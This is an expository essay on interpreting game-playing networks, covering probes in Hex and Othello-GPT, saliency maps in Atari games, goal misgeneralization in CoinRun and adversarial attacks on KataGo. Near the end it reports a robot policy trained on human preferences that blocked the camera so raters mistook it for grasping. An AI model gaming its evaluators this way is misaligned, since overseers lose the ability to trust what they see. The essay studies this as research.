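Lovering and colleagues avoided some of these coincidences by building their own positions. They tested nine concepts from guides for Hex players. Seven are useful patterns (the bridge, three larger connections of the same kind, a secure link to the edge and two kinds of ladder). The other two, dead cells and captured cells, are empty cells that a player shouldn't bother to fill.

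The dataset for each concept contained 2,500 constructed boards. Positive examples had the pattern somewhere on the board, with random enemy pieces around it. Negative examples had the same numbers of pieces, but the pattern's pieces were scattered. A probe therefore couldn't tell the two apart by counting pieces, as it might with positions from real games.

They also ran a control that moves every cell's contents to another cell, using the same rearrangement for every board. The shuffled boards contain the same information, but the patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. The researchers fitted new probes to the network's activations on these boards and defined selectivity as the ordinary probes' accuracy minus the new probes' accuracy. Probes identified the two ladder concepts easily, but selectivity was low, perhaps because ladders run along the edges and take so few forms that a probe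 can learn them even after shuffling.

Most of the nine concepts scored higher than this, though dead and captured cells scored lower. Patterns were easiest to read in the last layers when they could decide the game at once, and in the middle layers when the position was less urgent. The researchers also found that the agent had learned the layout of the board, which its designers hadn't built in. They compared the first-layer weights for different cells, and by late in training, neighboring cells had the most similar weights. This comparison used only the network's own weights, so the layout can't be something that a separately trained classifier learned for itself.

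A probe may find information that later layers never use, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Lovering and colleagues therefore added behavioral tests, with 100 boards per concept. By the end of training, the agent could make the game-saving replies for all seven useful patterns. But in 25 percent of the tests for dead and captured cells, it still filled cells that couldn't affect the result.

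The agent may have failed in those cases because it had little reason to avoid wasted moves, not because it didn't understand dead cells. Like AlphaGo, it was rewarded only for winning. In one position where it was already certain to win, it took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations.

The successes are also ambiguous, because the rival label "interrupt the opponent's soon-to-be-winning chain" fits all of them. This seriously weakens the claim that the agent uses seven separate concepts, and the order in which the abilities appeared weakens it further. The agent began to improve on the behavioral tests before the probes did, and the full program with its search improved before the network alone. So for part of training, the program was getting better at answering attacks on a bridge while the probes detected little sign of bridges, which is what a search that tries out replies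 would produce.

The probes could still detect the pattern on some boards where it lay in the middle and no chain was close to completion, so the network must register more than an urgent threat. But no evidence connects that information to the blocking moves. Lovering and colleagues didn't test whether the agent fails on the same boards where it doesn't recognize the pattern. Such a test would need a version of the agent from midway through training, because the final agent rarely fails.

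### Othello: "black" or "mine"

Researchers probed chess and Hex networks for concepts in the form that players use. The same approach led to a wrong conclusion about how a network stores the board in Othello. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's color, and the trapped discs then change color.

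In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, was given only lists of moves, never the board, and learned to predict legal next moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so the network can't have relied on memorized games.

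Li and colleagues then probed Othello-GPT's activations for whether each square was black, white or empty. Weighted-sum probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than their error of about 27 percent on an untrained network. A small two-layer network used as the probe reduced the error to 1.7 percent, but did hardly any better than the weighted-sum probes on the untrained network. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not in a simple linear form. They also altered the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit that board.

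Nanda writes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that he suspected such a powerful technique was hiding something simpler. Looking at individual neurons, he noticed that some fired on every other move. One of them responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colors on even-numbered moves. Both conditions are the same for the player about to move, since D1 is "theirs" and E2 is "mine", although they look unrelated when described in terms of black and white.

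Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, measured the difference this made:

| What the probe looked for | Type of probe | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | weighted sum | 75.0% |
| Black, white or empty | two-layer network | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours or empty | weighted sum | 99.6% |

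A little algebra shows why the simple probe failed. Let *m* be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal and white when they differ. A weighted sum gives each case the score *αm* + *βt* + *b*. The two black scores add up to 2*b*, and so do the two white scores, so no cutoff can have both black scores above it and both white scores below it. The two-layer probe could combine *m* and *t* in other ways, and Nanda speculates that it did.

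So the complex probe had probably been doing a small calculation that the network didn't need to do. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the simpler description was useful by using it to edit the activations. They changed a square from "yours" to "mine" by adding the matching direction. The network's predictions then contained an average of 0.10 errors per position, measured against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left unchanged. Li and colleagues' more elaborate method gave 0.12. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found the "mine" and "yours" representation, even in a network with only one layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used a different method on seven families of language models and also found evidence that they learn the board.

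The label "black" was a poor choice of coordinates that made a simple representation look complicated, though it wasn't exactly false, because a disc's color can be worked out from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the underlying representation would be linear, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, had expected it to be truly nonlinear. AlphaZero's designers had avoided this problem by presenting every position from the point of view of the player to move. No one had made a similar adjustment for every other concept on the chess list, and some of the pawn concepts that looked absent may be readable in terms that no chess player would think of.

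### Does Othello-GPT follow the rules?

Othello-GPT contains the state of the board and uses it, but the evidence mostly suggests that it does not follow the procedure a person would, which is to update the board after each move and then apply the rules.

A person updates the board up to 60 times in a game, while the network has only eight layers to work out the current position. Nanda and colleagues also checked whether the network computed a fully correct board before a correct set of legal moves. From about the middle of the game onward, the moves sometimes came first, and this became more common toward the end. By then, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so the network may be using a shortcut. But it still uses the board, since editing its representation of the board late in the game changed the predictions as expected.

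*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, proposes that the network combines a large number of local rules, many of which are usually but not always right. For example, one rule shifts B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs" if a player has just moved to A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. This is a mistake when B4 or C4 is already "mine", and later layers have to correct it. The report also identifies neurons that respond to particular arrangements that make a move legal. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers reduced the probability of the matching move by 1.5 percent on average and hardly affected other moves. The report doesn't rule out that the network has also learned a single compact algorithm.

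Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a larger scale in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted short decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activations. In layer 5, the trees described 913 of 2,048 neurons well, with an *r*² above 0.7. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, and checked whether the model's prediction of that move worsened more when the move depended on that pattern than when it depended on another.

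The move's probability fell more when the move depended on the targeted pattern, but how much more depends on the measure. Away from the center of the board, the average drop was 0.062 when the move depended on the pattern, twice the 0.031 drop when it didn't. The probability fell below one percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of the targeted cases, about ten times the 0.76 percent rate in the others. Even in the targeted cases, then, the move kept at least one percent of its original probability more than nine times out of ten. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they are missing other mechanisms.

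*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a student's follow-up, shows how easily a rule can look right. The student found neurons that seemed to detect when particular discs should flip, and the idea worked in the examples examined. The student then switched off every neuron except those whose rules applied to the current move. If the rules had been right, the network should still have flipped the correct discs, but it did no better than with all the neurons switched off, except in later layers, where many neurons remained active. The student considers this mild evidence against the idea that single neurons carry out readable rules, and notes that the code may have a bug. "Many local rules" is still the better-supported description of Othello-GPT, but it covers only part of the network.

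### The same network with different data

A probe also depends on the examples used to fit it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that recognizes scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They kept the network and methods the same but used labeled pictures from either ADE20k or Pascal.

One method names each neuron after the concept it responds to most. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names depending on whether the method used ADE20k or Pascal. Neuron 239 was a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal. Another method finds a direction in the activations for each concept, much as a probe does. For 32 concepts that this method learned reasonably well from both collections, the researchers compared the two directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for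 unrelated ones. The average cosine was about 0.08.

Each direction works on its own collection, so someone who used only one would have no reason to doubt it. But they can't both be *the* direction in which the network represents, say, a box. The collections differ in what they show and how often. Dogs appear in 12 percent of Pascal's pictures and 0.5 percent of ADE20k's, and the explanation of cornfields included "dog" only when Pascal was used.

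Ramaswamy and colleagues also question an assumption behind such explanations, that a network recognizes simple concepts first and builds its answer from them. They found that the concepts were often harder to learn than the scenes. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom", so the network may well recognize bathrooms without first recognizing these objects.

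The AlphaZero results have the same weakness, since all the positions came from human games. McGrath and colleagues had a good reason to use a fixed set of positions, which let them compare different stages of training. But AlphaZero learned from its own games, where the pieces may be arranged differently. Refitting the probes on those games and comparing the directions would show how much the choice of positions matters.

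### Equally accurate probes that measure different things

Recent work has turned from how accurate a probe is to what it measures. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, deliberately built probes that exploit misleading correlations and found that they were almost as accurate as ordinary ones. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof that accuracy can't reveal the problem. Let *T* be the concept a researcher wants, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and let *N* be something that often goes with it, such as praise for the food. Both are either 0 or 1. Compare two probes:

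*s*₁ = *T*  and  *s*₂ = *T* + *αN*, with *α* between 0 and 1

Every review that praises the service scores at least 1 on the second probe, and every other review scores at most *α*, which is less than 1. Both probes therefore separate the reviews perfectly, but the second probe's score also depends on what the review says about the food.

Klein tested how often this happens in two language models. He fitted many probes on data in which the unwanted attribute matched the concept 90 percent of the time, then edited texts to change only that attribute. For one model, rewriting the comments about food moved the scores of service probes by 54 to 83 percent of the gap between good and bad service, counting only the probes that were statistically as accurate as the best. Changing only the person's gender moved the scores of probes that distinguish surgeons from nurses by 9 to 42 percent of the corresponding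 gap.

The cause was mainly the data used to fit the probes. Writing in the first person has nothing to do with whether a product review is favorable, but when Klein selected reviews so that the two were correlated, the sentiment probes came to depend on first-person writing. When he fitted probes on data without the correlation, most of the effect disappeared, though some remained for the restaurant reviews. A language model wrote many of Klein's edits and was also one of the two models that judged whether the edits had changed anything else, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, though the proof doesn't depend on them.

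This favors the Hex study, whose artificial boards broke many of the correlations found in real games. The chess probes lacked this safeguard. A player with more material usually stands better, so a probe for Stockfish's total could rely heavily on material and still score well. Klein proposes choosing between probes by how well they do on examples where the concept and the feature that usually accompanies it disagree. This reduced the unwanted influence wherever it had been large, with little loss of accuracy. In chess, it would mean scoring the probe on positions where the side with less material stands better, such as those after a sound sacrifice.

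## Saliency maps and altered games in reinforcement learning

Researchers who study video-game agents often use saliency maps, which color the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. Unlike probes, saliency maps don't need a list of concepts, and the person looking at the map supplies the concept. The agents in these studies are trained by reinforcement learning. They play by trial and error, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward, usually points in the game.

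### From a blurred patch to a story

Let *x* be one frame of a game and *f*(*x*) the network's raw scores for the available moves. The experimenter blurs a small patch *i*, runs the network on the blurred frame *x*ᵢ, and measures how far the scores move:

saliency(*i*) = | *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ᵢ) |

The experimenter repeats this for every patch and lays the resulting heat map over the frame. Other versions cover a whole object with the background color, or use calculus to find how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output.

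This calculation does not involve goals, but the picture looks like a record of where somebody was looking. A viewer can easily assume that a bright patch on an object shows the agent attending to it, and that the agent therefore has a plan involving the object. The best-known example comes from Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. A player who clears a narrow tunnel through the wall can send the ball behind it, where the ball knocks out many bricks. Trained agents often make such tunnels. On some frames the saliency map is bright exactly where the bricks are missing, which seems to directly support the label "it aims at the tunnel".

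The map shows only that blurring that spot changes the network's output, not what the network uses the spot for. Blurring also changes the pixels without changing anything in the game, and Breakout never displays blurred bricks. The network never trained on such frames, so its output on them may be a poor guide to how it handles real ones.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used these maps. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers in a pool of 90. All 46 treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 (87 percent) also proposed an explanation of its behavior. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Researchers tested two of these by changing something in the picture and observing the agent's response, and supported the third with more saliency maps from more runs of the game.

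Some of the explanations were elaborate. One was that an agent in a racing game recognized the time of day from the background color and was preparing for a new race. Another was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy and was shooting at it. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what could show such a claim to be false. That may be a little strict. If the second claim means that the network responds to divers as it does to enemies, someone could test it by swapping one for the other and comparing the responses. But that meaning would have to be stated, and the word "misunderstood" leaves it unspecified.

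To prevent this, Atrey and colleagues propose a template for claims based on saliency:

{concept set *X*} is salient ⟹ agent has learned {representation *R*} resulting in {behavior *B*}

For Breakout, *X* is the bricks, *R* is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and *B* is moving the paddle to hit the ball toward it. Anyone who fills in all three has made a claim that an experiment could contradict.

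### Moving the tunnel, the score and the enemies

The experiments used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. The game then draws a normal frame from the altered positions, so the network never receives blurred or damaged images.

For Breakout, the team shifted the wall of bricks sideways by varying amounts. If the bright patch reflected an ability to spot tunnels, it should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the patch became weaker when the wall moved left and stronger when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so the team also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The original pattern still did not reappear. The team concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location.

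This is good evidence that the bright patch was not a response to tunnels in general, but weaker evidence against the label. The hypothesis includes a claim that the agent hits the ball toward the tunnel, but the test measured only saliency. An agent could aim at tunnels on both sides and still have lopsided maps, for instance if its scores for the available moves differ more on one side of the screen. A more direct test would count how often the ball enters tunnels in different columns and compare this with how often it hits the same columns when the wall is whole.

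The second experiment used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. As expected, the saliency maps nearly always highlighted the agent's own figure, but they often highlighted the displayed score just as strongly. Amidar runs the same way every time, so an agent could use the score to keep track of its place in a memorized route. The team reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down.

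All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in the original game. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 and was statistically significant for only one of the four changes. The map correctly drew attention to something odd that few people would have thought to check without it, but it didn't show what the agent did with the score or when its play was about to get worse.

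The third experiment tested the team's observation that enemies seemed brighter on the saliency maps when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. The team measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames and reported no correlation, although one of the five enemies showed a correlation of −0.28, which was in the predicted direction and far too strong to be chance. When the team moved the enemies nearer or farther, the correlations all fell between −0.06 and 0.04, and none was significant, so distance had not produced the stronger correlation. The pattern observers had seen was mostly not there, but this result again concerns the maps, and the agent may still have been avoiding enemies.

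Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses, not to support them. They tested only one type of agent on two games, but that is enough to show that inferring an explanation from a map is not reliable in general. In Breakout, the map changed even though the concept stayed the same, and in Amidar the agent's behavior changed without a change in the map.

### Pong: the ball or the other paddle

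In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and each side scores when the other misses. Trained agents easily beat the built-in opponent. Their saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so it seems natural to say that the agents track the ball and aim it past the opponent.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a problem with this description while building agents whose decisions people can read. Their agents take a list of the objects on the screen, calculate relations such as distance and speed, and choose a move with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

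The reason is that the game's program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. When the researchers let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be a more reliable cue.

They then hid the opponent's paddle but let the opponent keep playing. Both their readable agents and ordinary deep networks fell to about the level of random play. The game was still playable with the paddle hidden, since an agent trained without the opponent in its list of objects could play both versions.

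*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for a gentler change, in which the opponent's paddle stays visible but stands still after returning the ball. This should make little difference to an agent that steers by the ball. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. Agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, averaged 16.0 in the normal game and −12.6 in the changed one. Random play scored about −20, so the trained agents kept only a little of their ability.

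In a larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of deep-learning agent on the same change and found more mixed results. Five of them fell from scores between 5 and 20 to scores between −13 and −18. The sixth, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6. PPO agents that received simplified pictures of the objects, instead of the full screen, fell from 18 or 19 to 12. These agents therefore commonly, but not inevitably, rely on the opponent's paddle.

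The ordinary networks' strategy is also less clear than that of the readable ones. Their collapse shows that they need the opponent's paddle, but not that they ignore the ball, and they may well use both. Researchers could test this with the frozen paddle by recording whether the agent's paddle follows the moving ball or the stationary opponent, but these studies mainly report scores.

People and their tools can make the same substitution. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, built a program to recover a game's true rules from its memory. In Pong, it found the memory cell that holds the ball's vertical speed, but it also used that cell to explain how the opponent's paddle moves. The real rule moves the paddle up or down by comparing its position with the ball's. The wrong rule was simpler and nearly always matched the paddle's movement.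 The researchers suggest letting the program change the ball's speed and check whether the paddle responds directly.

### CoinRun: the coin or the end of the level

CoinRun works much like the imaginary grid with the green door. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

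An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, so the number of coins collected means little without a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, found that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13 percent of the time, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the trained agent's small advantage came from being better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues, who used an invisible coin as their baseline, also found that agents missed the real coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would. The coin may therefore have had a weak influence, and saying that the agent "ignores the coin" is a slight exaggeration.

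An agent that seems to seek the coin might instead have learned to run to the right, or to head for the wall beside which the coin always stood. Langosco and colleagues tested the wall explanation by making the end wall permeable. An agent seeking the wall should have stopped there or turned back, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued to the right.

The same agent also has a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training of the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and across 950 images they did not clearly differ depending on whether a coin was visible. So "it values the wall" fits the critic, while "it runs right" fits the part that chooses moves. A saliency map of the critic highlighted both the wall and the coin, so the map alone would not have settled which one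 the critic valued.

When just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Reliance on location was harder to remove in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. Those agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region.

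In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in training had favored shape over color, so it would be odd to call this choice a mistake without knowing what the agent was supposed to learn. For the same reason, describing the agent as seeking the line was more specific than the evidence allowed.

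### Failure and unfamiliarity

A failure in an altered game counts against a label only if an agent that fit the label would have succeeded there. In Pong, a network that tracked the ball might also have played badly once the opponent stopped moving, even though tracking the ball doesn't require the opponent to move. The ball and the opponent's paddle had stayed together throughout training, so frames with the two far apart were nearly new to the network. Any test that separates two things that always occurred together in training has this problem, but there are ways to judge how much of the failure is due to unfamiliarity.

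The most useful is to look at what the agent does when it fails. A CoinRun agent that had merely been confused would have died or got stuck. Instead it did exactly what "it runs to the right" predicts, and did it skillfully. Langosco and colleagues turn this idea into a calculation. For a recorded run τ, they compare how likely it is if the agent has some goal with how likely it is if the agent follows some fixed rule without one:

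*p*_agent(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*), summed over possible goals *R*

*p*_device(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*), summed over possible rules *d*

The weights η represent how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. If the reward is low but *p*_agent is larger, the researchers attribute the failure to the agent pursuing a different goal. On a small grid, an agent that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. An agent that had memorized a single route, and moved at random when it started elsewhere, had a probability of about 0.07. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible for larger environments and that the weights are hard to choose. The calculation also covers only the goals that someone has listed.

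A second way is to compare the change with another that is equally strange but shouldn't matter. In Breakout, Blüml and colleagues report that their PPO agent averaged 391 points in the normal game and 413 when all the bricks were red, but only 4 when the paddle and ball were red. So a new color on the screen was not enough to disrupt its play. The agent must have recognized the paddle or ball partly by color or brightness, and the label "it tracks the ball" is too broad if it implies a ball of any color. These scores don't refute a label for what the agent does once it has found the ball.

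The results for Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road, are more puzzling. Crossing should be trivial when all the cars are stopped, yet the PPO agent's score fell from 31 points to about 8, and an agent called MDQN fell from 34 to less than 1. The same agents scored 39 and 40 in another version that stops the cars at the edge, so the lack of movement can't fully explain the drop. The agents may have been waiting for the cars in front of them to pass, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

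It also helps to train a new agent on the altered game, to check that this kind of agent can learn it at all. The HackAtari study did this and let a few people, at least three per game, play both versions:

| Change to the game | PPO agent, normal game | Same agent, changed game | PPO agent trained on changed game | People, normal game | People, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
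| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing: player has only one usable arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

An agent trained on the changed version of Pong did very well, so the original agent failed because of what it had learned, not because of the game. People scored about the same as the failing agent in the changed version, but they were already poor at Pong and, unlike the agent, did no worse after the change.

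The zeros for Kangaroo and Donkey Kong are much harder to interpret, because agents trained on the changed games also scored zero. In Kangaroo, according to the game's documentation, the player is a mother who is supposed to climb to her captured joey. Delfosse and colleagues note that punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, and that agents tend to stay at the bottom and do that. Without monkeys, those points are gone, and an agent that learns by trial and error may never reach the joey. "It is trying to rescue the joey" is a bad label for these agents, but anyone could have seen that by watching them play the normal game. The zero adds little, and it doesn't show that the agent misunderstood its task, because the agent had learned to do what earned points.

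An agent may fail at an altered game simply because the change made the game harder. Blüml and colleagues argue that simplified games avoid this problem. If people do as well or better after the change, they reason, a drop in the agent's score must come from a flaw in what it learned. They recruited 128 or 134 people (the paper gives both figures) and assigned each one of 15 games. Participants practiced for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the normal game followed by the changed one, for 15 minutes each. Their average scores rose after the change in 13 of the 15 games. Of the deep-learning agents, IMPALA held up best, but it still lost more than half its score in 10 of the games.

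This improves on earlier tests and largely rules out the explanation that the changed games were harder, but it doesn't rule out unfamiliarity. Stopped cars are familiar to any adult but were absent from the training of a network that learned only from Freeway. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with the changed game, while the agents' weights were fixed. Because everyone played the normal game first, some of the rise in human scores may come from practice. The human results also varied between studies, with people improving in the changed Ms. Pac-Man maze in the smaller study and getting worse in the larger one. Blüml and colleagues attribute the decline to fatigue or to habits tied to the old maze.

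The simplified games therefore show that these agents' skills are narrow, which is enough to refute any label that predicts success in the changed game. They don't show which narrower label is right, or that the agent relies on a shortcut. In Boxing, for example, turning the player's figure red lowered the scores of all six deep-learning agents from at least 77 points to below zero, while PPO agents that received simplified pictures of the objects kept most or all of their score. The six agents evidently had trouble finding the player on the screen, but their way of boxing may have been sound. Pong and CoinRun are stronger cases because the researchers had a specific rival label and a change designed to test it. People also have to think of such changes, although researchers have trained opponents to search for weaknesses in Go programs.

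### A grasp seen from one camera

An agent can also appear to succeed because the observer can't see enough. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, describes training agents from human judgments instead of a programmed score. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, and the agent's reward came from a model of their choices. The paper reproduces the raters' instructions for several simulated robots, which were to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they actually saw. This was easy for most of the robots, where raters had to check, for example, whether a robot had moved to the right or whether a green dot was close to a red one.

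Grasping is harder to judge from a flat picture. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about the same work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Raters labeled this as grasping, and because their judgments were the reward, the mislabeling helped train the robot to do it. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. A second camera or an attempt to lift the object would also have exposed the mistake.

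The corrected story introduces new labels. OpenAI writes that such policies "trick the evaluators". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, refers to algorithms "bypassing human oversight" on manipulation tasks. These phrases describe the effect on the raters accurately enough, but they also suggest that the robot was aiming for it. Put more plainly, training reinforced a hand position that happened to look right from the camera's angle.

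Moving the camera would help distinguish these two descriptions. If the policy works by blocking the view, it should shift the hand to block the new one, provided the network receives some information about where the camera is. If the policy has only learned a position, the hand should stay where it was, now visibly beside the object.

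## Go programs tested by opponents trained to beat them

In the Atari studies, people had to think of each change to the game. Training a second program to beat the first can produce tests that nobody would have thought of. Researchers did this with KataGo, the strongest Go program freely available at the time. The result cast doubt on the seemingly safe claim that such programs understand which groups of stones will live.

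### Liberties, eyes and loops

Go players place stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one color connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A group that can't avoid capture is dead, even while it is still on the board.

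Most groups branch out across the board, but occasionally one runs around some enemy stones and connects to itself, forming a loop. Under the rules, a loop lives or dies by its liberties and eyes like any other group.

Ordinary games are a poor test of whether KataGo judges which groups live as people do, because loops are so rare in them. KataGo is far stronger than any professional, and people can't play well without making these judgments, so it was natural to conclude that KataGo makes them too. Freiesleben questioned this kind of inference from performance to concepts.

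### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo learned from self-play and, like AlphaZero, combines a network with a search. Search is usually measured in visits per move, with each visit adding roughly one position to those examined. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary that played only against fixed copies of KataGo, first early versions and then stronger ones with more search. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

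The first adversary exploited a scoring rule. KataGo would pass, which let the game end, while a few of the adversary's stones were still inside KataGo's territory. Under the computer rules in use, those stones kept the territory from counting. A human player would have called them dead, and KataGo's evaluation apparently treated them as dead too, so this failure is weak evidence against the label. The team stopped KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary.

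This opponent won by capturing loops of KataGo's stones. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 97 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Training the opponent took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

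The adversary is otherwise a poor player. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games on a public server. In one typical game, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90 percent before move 10. The adversary built a small group that looked dead. KataGo surrounded the group with a loop of stones, which the adversary surrounded in turn over more than a hundred moves. KataGo could have saved the loop until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In these games, KataGo typically estimates its chances of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

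Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used its method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on the server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves that only a computer could find. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

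Wang and colleagues write that their adversaries "trick" KataGo. The word fits better here than for the robot hand, since the adversary chooses moves partly by predicting KataGo's replies. But it still implies more than Wang and colleagues showed, because an adversary can learn which moves lead to wins without representing KataGo as mistaken about anything.

More search corrects some of these mistakes but not all of them. Pelrine's analysis included ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move when given a billion. The search follows the exact rules of capture, but it relies on the network to select which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions, and the misjudgment seems to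 come from the network.

### Changing one stone

A long game against a bizarre opponent produces unfamiliar positions, and a network might fail on them for that reason alone. To check this, Wang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete loop and one with the loop broken. In a pair based on a real game, they recolored a single stone, which changed the score by at most one point. In an artificial pair, they swapped the colors of two neighboring stones, which didn't change the score. Within each pair, the same groups lived and died, their liberties were the same, and so were the best moves.

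Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions in a pair very differently. Since the correct evaluation is the same for both, at least one of KataGo's must be badly wrong. The rarity of loops could still explain the difference, but the general strangeness of the board can't, because both positions are about equally strange.

The team then searched the network for activations that changed when the loop was broken. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one activation for every point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels changed across the whole board, and no earlier layer had a comparable change. The same channels stood out when the team compared the original network with a later version trained on loops. As a control, the team moved a stone in a position whose loop was already broken, and the channels did not stand out.

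These channels may carry something closer to "this group is safe" than to "this is a loop", so calling them loop detectors could be misleading. The difference between the loop and the broken loop was fainter when the loop was safe from capture. The team suggests that the network already had good reason to rate such a group as safe, so the loop added less. However, that pair isn't a clean comparison, because the broken loop could still be completed and the network may already have been treating it partly as a loop.

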